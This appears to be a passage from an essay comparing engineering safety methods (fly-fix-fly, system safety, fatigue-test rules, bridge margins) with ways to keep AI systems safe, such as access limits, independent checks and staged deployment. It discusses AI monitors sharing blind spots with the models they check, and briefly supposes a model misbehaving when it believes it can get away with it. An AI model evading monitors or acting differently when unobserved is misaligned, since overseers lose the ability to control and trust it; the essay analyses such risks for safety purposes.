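Engineers have already had to build things that must be safe the first time. *History of System Safety* (Braman, 2018) says early aviation relied on "fly-fix-fly", in which people flew an aircraft until it crashed, fixed the design and flew again. That was not good enough for systems that had to be safe from the start, so engineers developed system safety, which applies the lessons of past accidents during design. Flight Safety Australia's *100 things that make safer skies* notes that the nuclear and the oil and gas industries also have to act in advance, because a single accident can be catastrophic. Their methods reduce the risk but do not remove it, as Chernobyl and Deepwater Horizon showed. These methods also work best on machines whose parts engineers understand, and Soares complains that nobody understands the parts of a modern AI.

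A margin for AI could be a limit on what a system can reach, such as no internet access or no spending without a person's approval. Like the weight of the George Washington Bridge, such a limit could help against an unforeseen failure, but only if it works. In the 2026 incidents, a separate check for outgoing connections might have caught the configuration error that left the models online. Two checks are much less useful if they share a weakness, as the two lugs on the Louisville aircraft shared a bearing. An AI monitor trained like the model it checks may have the same blind spots.

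Staged deployment means giving a system a little responsibility, watching what happens and then giving it more. For example, since 1998 US rules have allowed a new airliner to enter service before its full fatigue test is complete, but no aircraft may make more than half as many flights as the test has already simulated. Under that rule, before any Comet cracked in service, engineers would have seen a test cabin last at least twice as many flights in the tank.

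Expanding a system's use in small steps limits the damage from failures, provided that people can survive each failure and notice it. If a system completes n tasks without a serious failure, its failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 per cent confidence. After 1,000 tasks without a serious failure, the rate could therefore be 0.3 per cent. At that rate, expanding to 10,000 tasks could lead to about 30 serious failures, and expanding to a million could lead to about 3,000.

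This calculation assumes that the later tasks are like the earlier ones, but in Soares's story about Bob they are different. The airliner rule works because engineers know that fatigue increases with the number of flights. A developer could copy it by letting a model work unattended only on tasks at most half as long as those it had passed in testing. But this limit would not help much if the danger depended on whether the model believed it could get away with misbehaving.

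*Giving AIs safe motivations* takes a middle position, arguing that making AI motives safe will need significant scientific progress and expressing the hope that AI systems will do much of the research. On this view, developers use margins and stages to gain time to develop a theory. Soares objects that AIs will be able to improve AI capabilities long before they can help with alignment. The deflection theory is a good precedent for that worry, because it helped engineers build thinner decks before anyone had worked out how wind would affect them.

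Whether margins can provide enough time depends on how fast AI improves. Bridge decks took about thirty years to become as slender as Tacoma's. If the right measure for AI is the length of task a model can complete, and that length keeps doubling every 3.6 months, a tenfold margin would last about a year.
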